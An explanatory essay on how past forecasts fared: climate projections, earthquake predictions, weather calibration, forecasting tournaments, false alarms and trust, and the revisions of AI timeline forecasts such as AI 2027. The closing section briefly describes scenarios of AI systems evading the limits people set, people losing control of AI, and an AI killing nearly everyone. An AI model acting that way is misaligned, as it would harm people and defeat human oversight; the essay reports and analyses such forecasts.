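In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 projections of global warming, the oldest from 1970. The projections came from early papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to calculate them, and from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Hausfather's team compared each projection with the warming measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, and called it consistent if the difference was within the margin of error. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

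A warming projection combines two forecasts. One concerns physics, and says how much the planet warms for a given "forcing", which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. The other says how much forcing people will cause, which depends on economic growth, technology and politics. To score the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the forcing:

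Implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared 17 projections with observed warming. For each projection, it divided the projected warming by the change in forcing the projection had assumed, then multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It did the same for the real world, using observed warming and estimates of the forcing that occurred. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

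The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA. The scenario the team called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Since 1.54/1.27 is about 1.21, the model overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by roughly a fifth, which is within the margin of error.

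This adjustment resembles the defence that a forecast's conditions were never met. It is sounder than most such defences because Hansen's team published their assumptions in 1988, and scientists can measure the gases independently of the temperature. The adjustment can also count against a forecaster. In the table, a skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecast did no better than predicting no warming.

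| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after allowing for actual forcing | Consistent with observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Only on temperature |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | On neither |
| Hansen, 1988, high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 | Only after the adjustment |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 | Only after the adjustment |
| Hansen, 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 | On neither |
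| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | On both |

Mitchell's projection got the temperature almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out. It ignored the ocean's slow absorption of heat, which made the modelled planet too sensitive, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. Across all 17 projections, the average skill score was 0.69 both with and without the adjustment. More projections passed after the adjustment, probably in part because nobody knows the actual forcing precisely, which widens the margin of error.

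Hausfather and colleagues chose their method after the temperatures were known, and one of them works at the NASA institute where Hansen's team built its model. But they reported the failures and published their code, so a sceptic can redo the calculation. Their results are of limited use to someone planning sea walls, who needs to know the actual temperature and therefore needs a forecast of emissions too. Most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide.

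Modellers' projections of other quantities have done fairly well in later tests. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison with thirty years of satellite data. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely figure in 1996 was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose 9. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so here too errors partly cancelled. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* reports that regional projections, with ranges meant to be right 90% of the time, agreed with filtered observations over 96% of the ocean. Projections of Arctic sea ice were less accurate. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* acknowledges that early models made the ice "much too stable", and that it took several generations of models to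 get the trend about right.

### Predicting one earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, a village in central California, about every 22 years since 1857. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh expected the next one before 1993. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of experts, endorsed the forecast in 1985, and the US Geological Survey warned the state, according to the California Integrated Seismic Network. Scientists placed instruments around the fault and waited, but the earthquake didn't come until 28 September 2004.

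*The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) argues that the prediction was wrong rather than just late. The forecast had given a 95% chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993. The 2004 earthquake also differed in character from the one predicted, and a much simpler hypothesis would have led people to expect it. If such earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, there would be about a one in three chance of one between 1985 and 1993, and nearly a 60% chance of one by September 2004. The instruments recorded no obvious warning signs before the earthquake, so *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) concludes that reliable short-term prediction was not yet achievable.

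Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days, because he thought strong tides would trigger it. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) report in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* that he gave similar odds for Tokyo and for a fault in California. In a memo, a supporter put the chance of at least one of the three at 87% and said Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere in a broad band of northern latitudes. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

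By then, Missouri homeowners had spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance. Newspaper advertisements for a $99 video of Browning said he had foreseen the eruption of Mount St Helens and the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. He had not published a method that others could check, and Spence and colleagues do not credit him with any successful prediction. Most seismologists ignored him, hoping the story would fade. When they did speak, they tended to say that nobody can predict earthquakes but one is always possible, which many people took to mean that he might be right.

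The expert council rejected Browning's forecast, though too late to calm many people. But it had endorsed the Parkfield forecast, which also failed, so expert review alone was not enough to identify a reliable method.

### Forecasts that nobody can edit

Seismologists now have a stricter procedure for testing forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) began work in California in 2007, building on a five-year contest that started the year before. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Participants first agree on the region, period, source of earthquake data and scoring method. They divide the region into small cells, and each modeller states how many earthquakes of each size to expect in every cell. Modellers can't change anything after that. If a forecast updates daily,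 the modeller hands over the program and a testing centre runs it.

The centre then calculates the probability each forecast gave to the earthquakes that occurred. Suppose two modellers each expect one earthquake in a region of 100 cells. One forecasts 0.01 earthquakes in each cell. The other forecasts 0.5 in a single cell and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. If the earthquake hits the favoured cell, the second forecast made it 50 times as likely as the first did. If it hits any other cell, the second made it about half as likely. Being specific can therefore raise a modeller's score a lot, but it lowers the score when the modeller is wrong.

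By 2018 CSEP had four testing centres and was scoring more than 400 models and versions. A fairly simple model won the original Californian contest. It forecasts larger earthquakes where many small ones have recently occurred, and it did better than models based on geological faults or the slow stretching of the ground. During aftershock sequences, models that update with each new earthquake gave probabilities 100 to 1,000 times more informative than models that ignore recent events.

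After the first five years, researchers combined the winning model with its rivals to make 16 hybrids. On earthquakes that had already happened, several hybrids beat the winner by a statistically significant margin, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. Bayona, Savran and colleagues then scored the hybrids on the 40 target earthquakes of the next ten years and found none significantly better than the original (*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, 2022). Forty earthquakes, many of them in clusters, are too few to rule out a small improvement, but the hybrids' earlier advantage had largely come from fitting past data. Hiding part of the old data from a model doesn't fully prevent this, because, as *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) points out, the modeller may still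 know what happened.

Other results are mixed. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period with 597 earthquakes large enough to count. About 95% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' sizes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Newer models generally did better. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* that the models' rankings stayed stable over ten years and that the best models used fault maps and more than a century of records. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster.

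Even this system provides little evidence about the worst disasters. Of the 40 Californian earthquakes that Bayona and colleagues used, only five reached magnitude 6 and one reached magnitude 7. Seismologists extend their results to larger earthquakes using the well-established rule that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Forecasters of famine or social collapse have no comparable rule for estimating the likelihood of large disasters from the frequency of small ones.

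### Why weather forecasters are calibrated

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities since the 1960s. When the researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked them in the 1970s, it had rained about 30% of the time when forecasters said 30%, and the other probabilities were similarly accurate. If it rains after about 30 of a hundred 30% forecasts, the true frequency is unlikely to be below 20% or above 40%, and a busy office can make a hundred within a few months.

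Murphy also found signs that feedback causes some of this accuracy. In the early 1980s he and Harald Daan had Dutch forecasters give probabilities for wind, visibility and rain at Zierikzee. In the first year the forecasters overestimated the probability of bad weather. Murphy and Daan then showed them their results, and the second year's forecasts were better calibrated. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

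Feedback doesn't help much if forecasters have a reason to ignore it. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so exaggerating small chances of rain kept them happy.

People who forecast catastrophes get almost no feedback of this kind. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would, after fifty years without the disaster, give the lower one only a 62% chance of being right, and both forecasters would probably have retired by then. Forecasters do get blamed for their errors, however. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes how intelligence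 analysts became more inclined to see threats after they were criticised for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, then less inclined after they were criticised over Iraq's missing weapons. Analysts who react only to their latest error can swing back and forth like this indefinitely without becoming more accurate.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament to find out whether people could forecast better. Five university teams gave daily probabilities for events such as a ruler losing power by a certain date, and the agency scored every team by the same rule. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and, as Mellers and colleagues explain, randomly assigned them to different conditions so it could measure what each method contributed.

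*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* describes three methods. Some volunteers were trained in probability and taught to start from a reference class and average several estimates. The training took less than an hour, and in each of the four years it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with those of untrained volunteers. Some worked in teams that shared information and argued about their reasons. The project also tracked everybody's scores and put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

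In Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, finding the superforecasters adds about 40% to accuracy, teaming and training add about 10% each, and the formula for combining forecasts adds another 25%. The formula moves a group's average forecast towards 0% or 100% because the group's members know different things. If three people start from even odds and each reach 70% from entirely separate evidence, their combined evidence justifies about 93%, but it justifies only 70% if they have all read the same article.

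If luck alone had put superforecasters in the top 2% for a year, they should have fallen back towards the average afterwards. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, and concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". People weren't randomly assigned to be superforecasters, though, so their accuracy reflects their talent as well as the benefits of elite teammates and the motivation that came with the title.

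All of this skill was in short-range forecasts. Most of the questions closed within a few months, and hardly any ran longer than a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, approaching chance at about five years. In 2023 he and several colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Some long-range skill therefore seems possible on slow-moving subjects. The climate projections stayed accurate for longer, up to 40 years, but only for a physical quantity and only given the forcing.

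### How strong is the evidence for each practice?

These communities may be accurate because of what they study. Meteorologists' record-keeping doesn't change the physics of the atmosphere. Seismologists have adopted some of the strictest scoring in science and still can't say when the next large earthquake will strike. They learned from scoring that they had very little skill at predicting single earthquakes, and they turned to forecasting earthquake rates.

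Randomized experiments give the best evidence that a practice improves forecasts, and only training and teamwork have clearly improved accuracy in them. The volunteers in these experiments answered questions about the next few months, so the same training may help less, or not at all, in forecasting a catastrophe twenty years away.

The hybrid earthquake models are strong evidence that testing a forecast registered in advance measures a model's skill more accurately than fitting the model to old data. Registration probably also makes forecasters better over time, since modellers who learn which of their ideas failed can drop them, but the hybrids don't show this. The newer Californian models did improve, though they also had better data.

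The effect of outside scoring is harder to isolate. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recommend tournaments as a fair way for rival views to compete, but the same outside scorer judged every team in theirs, so they had no teams without outside scoring for comparison. The main argument for outside scoring is that experts in Tetlock's earlier study judged their own forecasts generously.

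Conditional forecasts can be scored fairly, as the climate projections show, but only if the forecaster states the condition in numbers and someone else can measure it. Schorlemmer and colleagues avoid disputes over data by agreeing on the source in advance. There is no good evidence that stating conditions makes the forecast itself more accurate.

In the Good Judgment Project, people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps tended to be more accurate. This gives some support to keeping public records of changes, but it doesn't show that updating helped, because careful people may both update more often and forecast better. Publishing forecasts also lets outsiders check them. Climate scientists have posted comparisons of their models with observations since 2009, and RealClimate (2026) added the figures for 2025 in January. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark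 database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, released the Californian forecasts along with the software that scores them. They report in their supplementary material that system failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, so the archive has gaps.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and others to state probabilities. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to people with good records and was then moved closer to 0% or 100%. The traders used play money, so real money might have changed the result. Bets force people to agree on terms, as Simmons and Ehrlich had to, but one bet is too small a sample to measure anyone's accuracy.

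Rewarding internal critics has the least evidence behind it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. An organisation may therefore gain more by keeping people who already disagree than by paying someone to object. But the experiments measured the quality of people's ideas and involved no forecasting.

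## Do false alarms cost forecasters the public's trust?

Most people hear a forecaster's warning and later notice whether anything happened, but they never see the forecaster's Brier score. According to the cry-wolf hypothesis, each false alarm makes them less likely to act on the next warning.

To confirm that false alarms reduce the public's trust in forecasters, researchers need to show that people who have lived through more false alarms respond less to a later warning than similar people who have lived through fewer. Complaints about false alarms aren't enough evidence, because people can complain and still take shelter. Failure to act on a warning isn't enough either, because people may have had nowhere to go.

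### Tornadoes and hurricanes

For about three-quarters of American tornado warnings, no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, and it varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, depending on how the ratio was measured.

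That is a large effect, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places where forecasters struggle to tell which storms will produce tornadoes may also be dangerous for reasons Simmons and Sutter did not account for.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a warning there, and asked what they had done. For each additional ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, and how common they thought false alarms were didn't predict what they did. If false alarms discouraged action by destroying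 trust, people ought to notice them. The survey's response rate was only 11%, and because everyone in a county shares the same ratio, it effectively compares 17 places that may differ in many other ways.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in online surveys of about 4,000 people in the American Southeast. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the true average for their counties was nearly 90%. The actual ratio didn't predict whether they had taken action. The margins of error imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio would lower the odds of acting by about 6% at most, a third of the drop Trainor and colleagues found. Respondents also said that false alarms left them relieved and grateful, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning. But people's predictions of their own behaviour are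 weak evidence, and these respondents were recalling tornadoes from longer ago than the people Trainor's team telephoned were.

Hurricane studies have mostly found that people forgive false alarms. In 1996, officials told people on the Carolina coast to evacuate twice in two months, first for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary first evacuation had little effect on whether people left for Fran. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc 2014) cites an earlier analysis that reached a similar conclusion, but also a 2006 study in which past false alarms contributed to people's decisions not to evacuate.

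People forgive hurricane forecasters for false alarms, perhaps because anyone with a television can watch the storm turn away. LeClerc mentions research on warning systems in cars, where drivers tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. If the same is true of forecasts, forecasters who explain a false alarm well may keep trust they would lose by saying nothing.

### Salting the roads

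Researchers can control the false alarms in an experiment. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. LeClerc's dissertation describes 354 students who each played 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing.

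The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer advised using salt. They also told some students the probability of freezing. A compliance score of 1 means that students' choices matched the advice no more often than the choices of students who had never seen it.

| Computer advises salt at | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
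|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students gave little weight to a computer's advice when it recommended salting almost every night. They gave even less to the computer with the fewest false alarms, and rightly, because it missed most of the freezes. Raising the threshold for recommending salt from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. Stating the probability of a freeze helped more. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, where the lowest possible was $920. Trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

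Even the most reliable computer in the experiment gave more false alarms than correct ones, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source whose alarms are usually right.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a bigger benefit from probabilities. Subjects played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. When the forecast called for a change from what players would normally do, they made the right choice 88 to 94% of the time if they saw a probability, but only 62 to 68% if they saw a bare recommendation. False alarms made players in both groups less willing to change course later, and the effect was stronger with bare recommendations. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did not work as well as giving the probability.

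Giving the probability of an unlikely disaster may make people less likely to take precautions, even when those precautions are worthwhile. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth the money once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was only slightly higher, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because 20% sounded safe.

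### Doubt and admitted mistakes

The students had 60 nights to learn whether the probabilities were reliable, but people who read a forecast for 2050 can't check it. They have to judge the forecaster by other signs, which might include candour about uncertainty.

In a 2019 experiment, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise. Readers trusted scientists more when the prediction came with a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that putting a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. These results suggest that people accept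 uncertainty more readily when they are told its limits, but neither team measured trust after a forecast had failed.

Admitting a mistake also seems to help, at least in surveys. Charles Ebersole and colleagues reported in 2016 that Americans judged scientists less by whether a finding held up than by how the scientists responded when other researchers couldn't reproduce it. The scientists were imaginary and their mistakes hadn't harmed the respondents, so trust may be harder to repair after real losses. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who saw inaccurate forecasts first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved, though nobody had acknowledged or explained the errors.

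### Seventy-nine climate apocalypses

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, studied predictions much closer to those of catastrophe forecasters. They gathered 79 forecasts, the earliest from 1970, that climate change would cause an apocalypse. Their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), gives the main figures. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predictions had expired, and all 48 were wrong. About 43% of the full set mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and other people in fewer than half of theirs.

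Fischbeck compares this record to the boy who cried wolf, and the two researchers argue that a string of failures can undermine trust in climate science. That is a plausible inference, but they counted predictions and search results, and the release contains no measurements of what the public believes. Gallup's polling over part of the same period shows no obvious collapse in public concern. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 25% in 2011 to 45% in 2017, although worry isn't the same as trust and might have risen faster without the failed predictions.

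Rode and Fischbeck also found that predictions that didn't mention uncertainty had more search results. They suspect that the media prefer confident voices to scientific ones, but fame could also explain the pattern. The release calls Paul Ehrlich and Prince Charles "serial failed forecasters", and journalists would probably have quoted a prince whether or not he mentioned uncertainty.

Some of the predictions counted as expired are also hard to score. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people didn't act by a certain date. Once such a date passes, we may not yet be able to tell whether the damage has become irreversible. But he then repeated the warning with a new date, which makes sense only if the old date was wrong.

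### When a false alarm is worth it

Forecasters who warn too often usually argue that missing a disaster is worse. In 1976, for example, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean, and the feared eruption never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn elsewhere have drawn criticism for years. One such failure was at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where officials held off evacuating, partly for fear of a false alarm, and an eruption in 1985 killed about 23,000 people. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, warns that officials who worry about tiring the public may still delay or play down warnings.

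The argument for warning early has an exact form. Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the disaster came. If the disaster has probability *p*, acting prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*L*

For salting the roads, *C*/*L* was $1,000/$5,000, or 20%. A student who always followed the computer set to 20% would have had 29 false alarms over the 60 nights and spent $55,000. The computer set to 40% gave only eight false alarms, but following it would have cost $70,000.

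The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If evacuating a town costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the mayor should order it at any probability above 2%. At exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 evacuations would be unnecessary and the policy would still break even. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the warnings were a mistake. But *L* includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If evacuating would prevent only $50 million of the harm, the threshold would double to 4%.

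None of this justifies exaggerating *p*. The size of the disaster is already in *L*, so a forecaster who raises the probability because the disaster would be terrible counts it twice. People also need the true figure because they have different thresholds for acting. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a flood. A hospital that can prevent $5 million of damage by spending $50,000 has a threshold of 1% and should act. A warehouse that would spend the same to protect $500,000 of stock has a threshold of 10% and should wait. If the forecaster says 30% to make sure the hospital acts, the warehouse spends $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $15,000.

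Exaggeration also damages a forecaster's record. If the chance of a flood is 3% each time, twenty warnings in a row will pass without one 54% of the time. If the chance is 30%, that will happen less than once in a thousand. After twenty such warnings, an audience that kept count would have good reason to ignore a forecaster who had exaggerated a 3% chance to 30%, but little reason to doubt one who had said 3%.

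Some audiences don't track how often a forecaster's warnings come true. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear a 5% warning, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. Bolton and Katok's players behaved a little like this, since false alarms put them off even when they had seen the probabilities.

Authorities that issue only yes-or-no warnings have a harder choice. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) alters the standard calculation by assuming that people comply less as false alarms increase. Under that assumption, it can be better to warn less often. The Christian Science Monitor reports in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that tornado forecasters have since raised their threshold for warnings. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that this has no net benefit, because missed tornadoes and shorter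 notice offset the benefit of fewer false alarms.

### From many local warnings to one global one

The cost–loss rule applies to a global catastrophe as well as to an icy road, but it gives less guidance about the catastrophe. Nobody knows *C* or *L* precisely, and someone who assumes a large enough *L* can justify almost any action at almost any probability. The decision then depends heavily on *p*, which is another reason not to exaggerate *p*.

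The findings about trust apply less clearly to forecasts of global catastrophe. People in tornado country hear many warnings from one agency, and some of the tornadoes arrive. The students saw the roads freeze on 18 nights out of 60. Forecasters of global catastrophe have no such successes to point to, and people can't learn from a single alarm, such as Y2K, how far to trust the next one. Stated probabilities may have helped the students because the students could compare them with the weather. No study described here tested whether a probability helps when nobody can check it for decades.

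We also don't know whom people blame for a false alarm. In the fable, one boy gives every alarm, but climate warnings come from thousands of scientists, campaigners and politicians. Rode and Fischbeck assume that a campaigner's failed prediction also reduces trust in scientists. That may be true, or people may only stop listening to that campaigner.

Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to "think small" by making regular short-term predictions with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how accurate each forecaster is. Weather forecasters already do this, so people who hear their hurricane warnings have also heard their forecasts of rain. It is unclear whether trust earned on small predictions extends to a prediction of global disaster, but researchers could test this by showing some readers a forecaster's full record, including the misses, before they read the warning, and then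 seeing who acts on it.

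## How accurate have AI risk forecasts been, and how were they revised?

The AI risk community's main forecast is about a catastrophe in which AI kills or permanently disempowers most people. Before believing it, readers could check AI forecasters' record on smaller, dated predictions. Most of these are capability forecasts, about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. Others are incident forecasts, about AI systems causing harm or evading the limits people set for them.

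A forecaster who is right about AI capability may still be wrong about catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI surpasses human researchers by 2030, a 20% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control is catastrophic. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5%. If AI does surpass human researchers by 2030, the estimate should rise only to 10%, because that event isn't evidence about the other two steps. A second forecaster who gives a 1% chance of losing control, but otherwise agrees, would go from 0.25% to 0.5%. Both could have perfect records on capability and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of twenty.

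METR considered the two questions separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### The AI 2027 scenario

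*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of an imaginary AI company. The company's AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, takes over the company's research, and is far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other its developers slow down in time. The five authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and included many numbers that readers could check.

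AI 2027 was too detailed to be likely to come true as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. For example, they gave the AIs one particular set of goals, which he recalls rating at perhaps 10 or 20% likely. If AIs turn out to have different goals, that would hardly count against the forecast, but it is fair to score its predictions about the pace of progress.

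The date in the title caused more trouble. It was the authors' most likely year for AGI, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

When the AI Futures Project published longer estimates that winter, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the new medians with 2027, the year the group had previously considered most likely. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the change look a year longer. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error, along with reports that mistook Lifland's settings on the group's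 website for Kokotajlo's opinion. Naming the scenario after its most likely year made the first error easy to make, and the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians prominently.

### Later, then sooner

The table gives the authors' published medians. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

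| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | – |
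| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In 2025 the group had several reasons to expect a longer wait. Lifland cited errors in its model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. A critic persuaded the group that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical run of the model. By November, Kokotajlo was saying events were moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

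These changes were small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 when the scenario came out. The oldest figures are rough because the AI Futures Project inferred some of them from other forecasts the two men had made.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that progress on its quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid 2029. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow,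 they moved the period to between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

The 65% average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress matched the pace in the group's own model but was only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph.

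The average also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. They also reported the average over individual predictions, which was 75%, but thought it was a worse indicator. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75% on their preferred measure too, and in August they put the pace at 70 to 90%.

By then the group had twice shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in April that, with new models, the length of task AI could complete was growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is the hardest part of his revision for outsiders to check, and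 at one doubling every four months it alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total.

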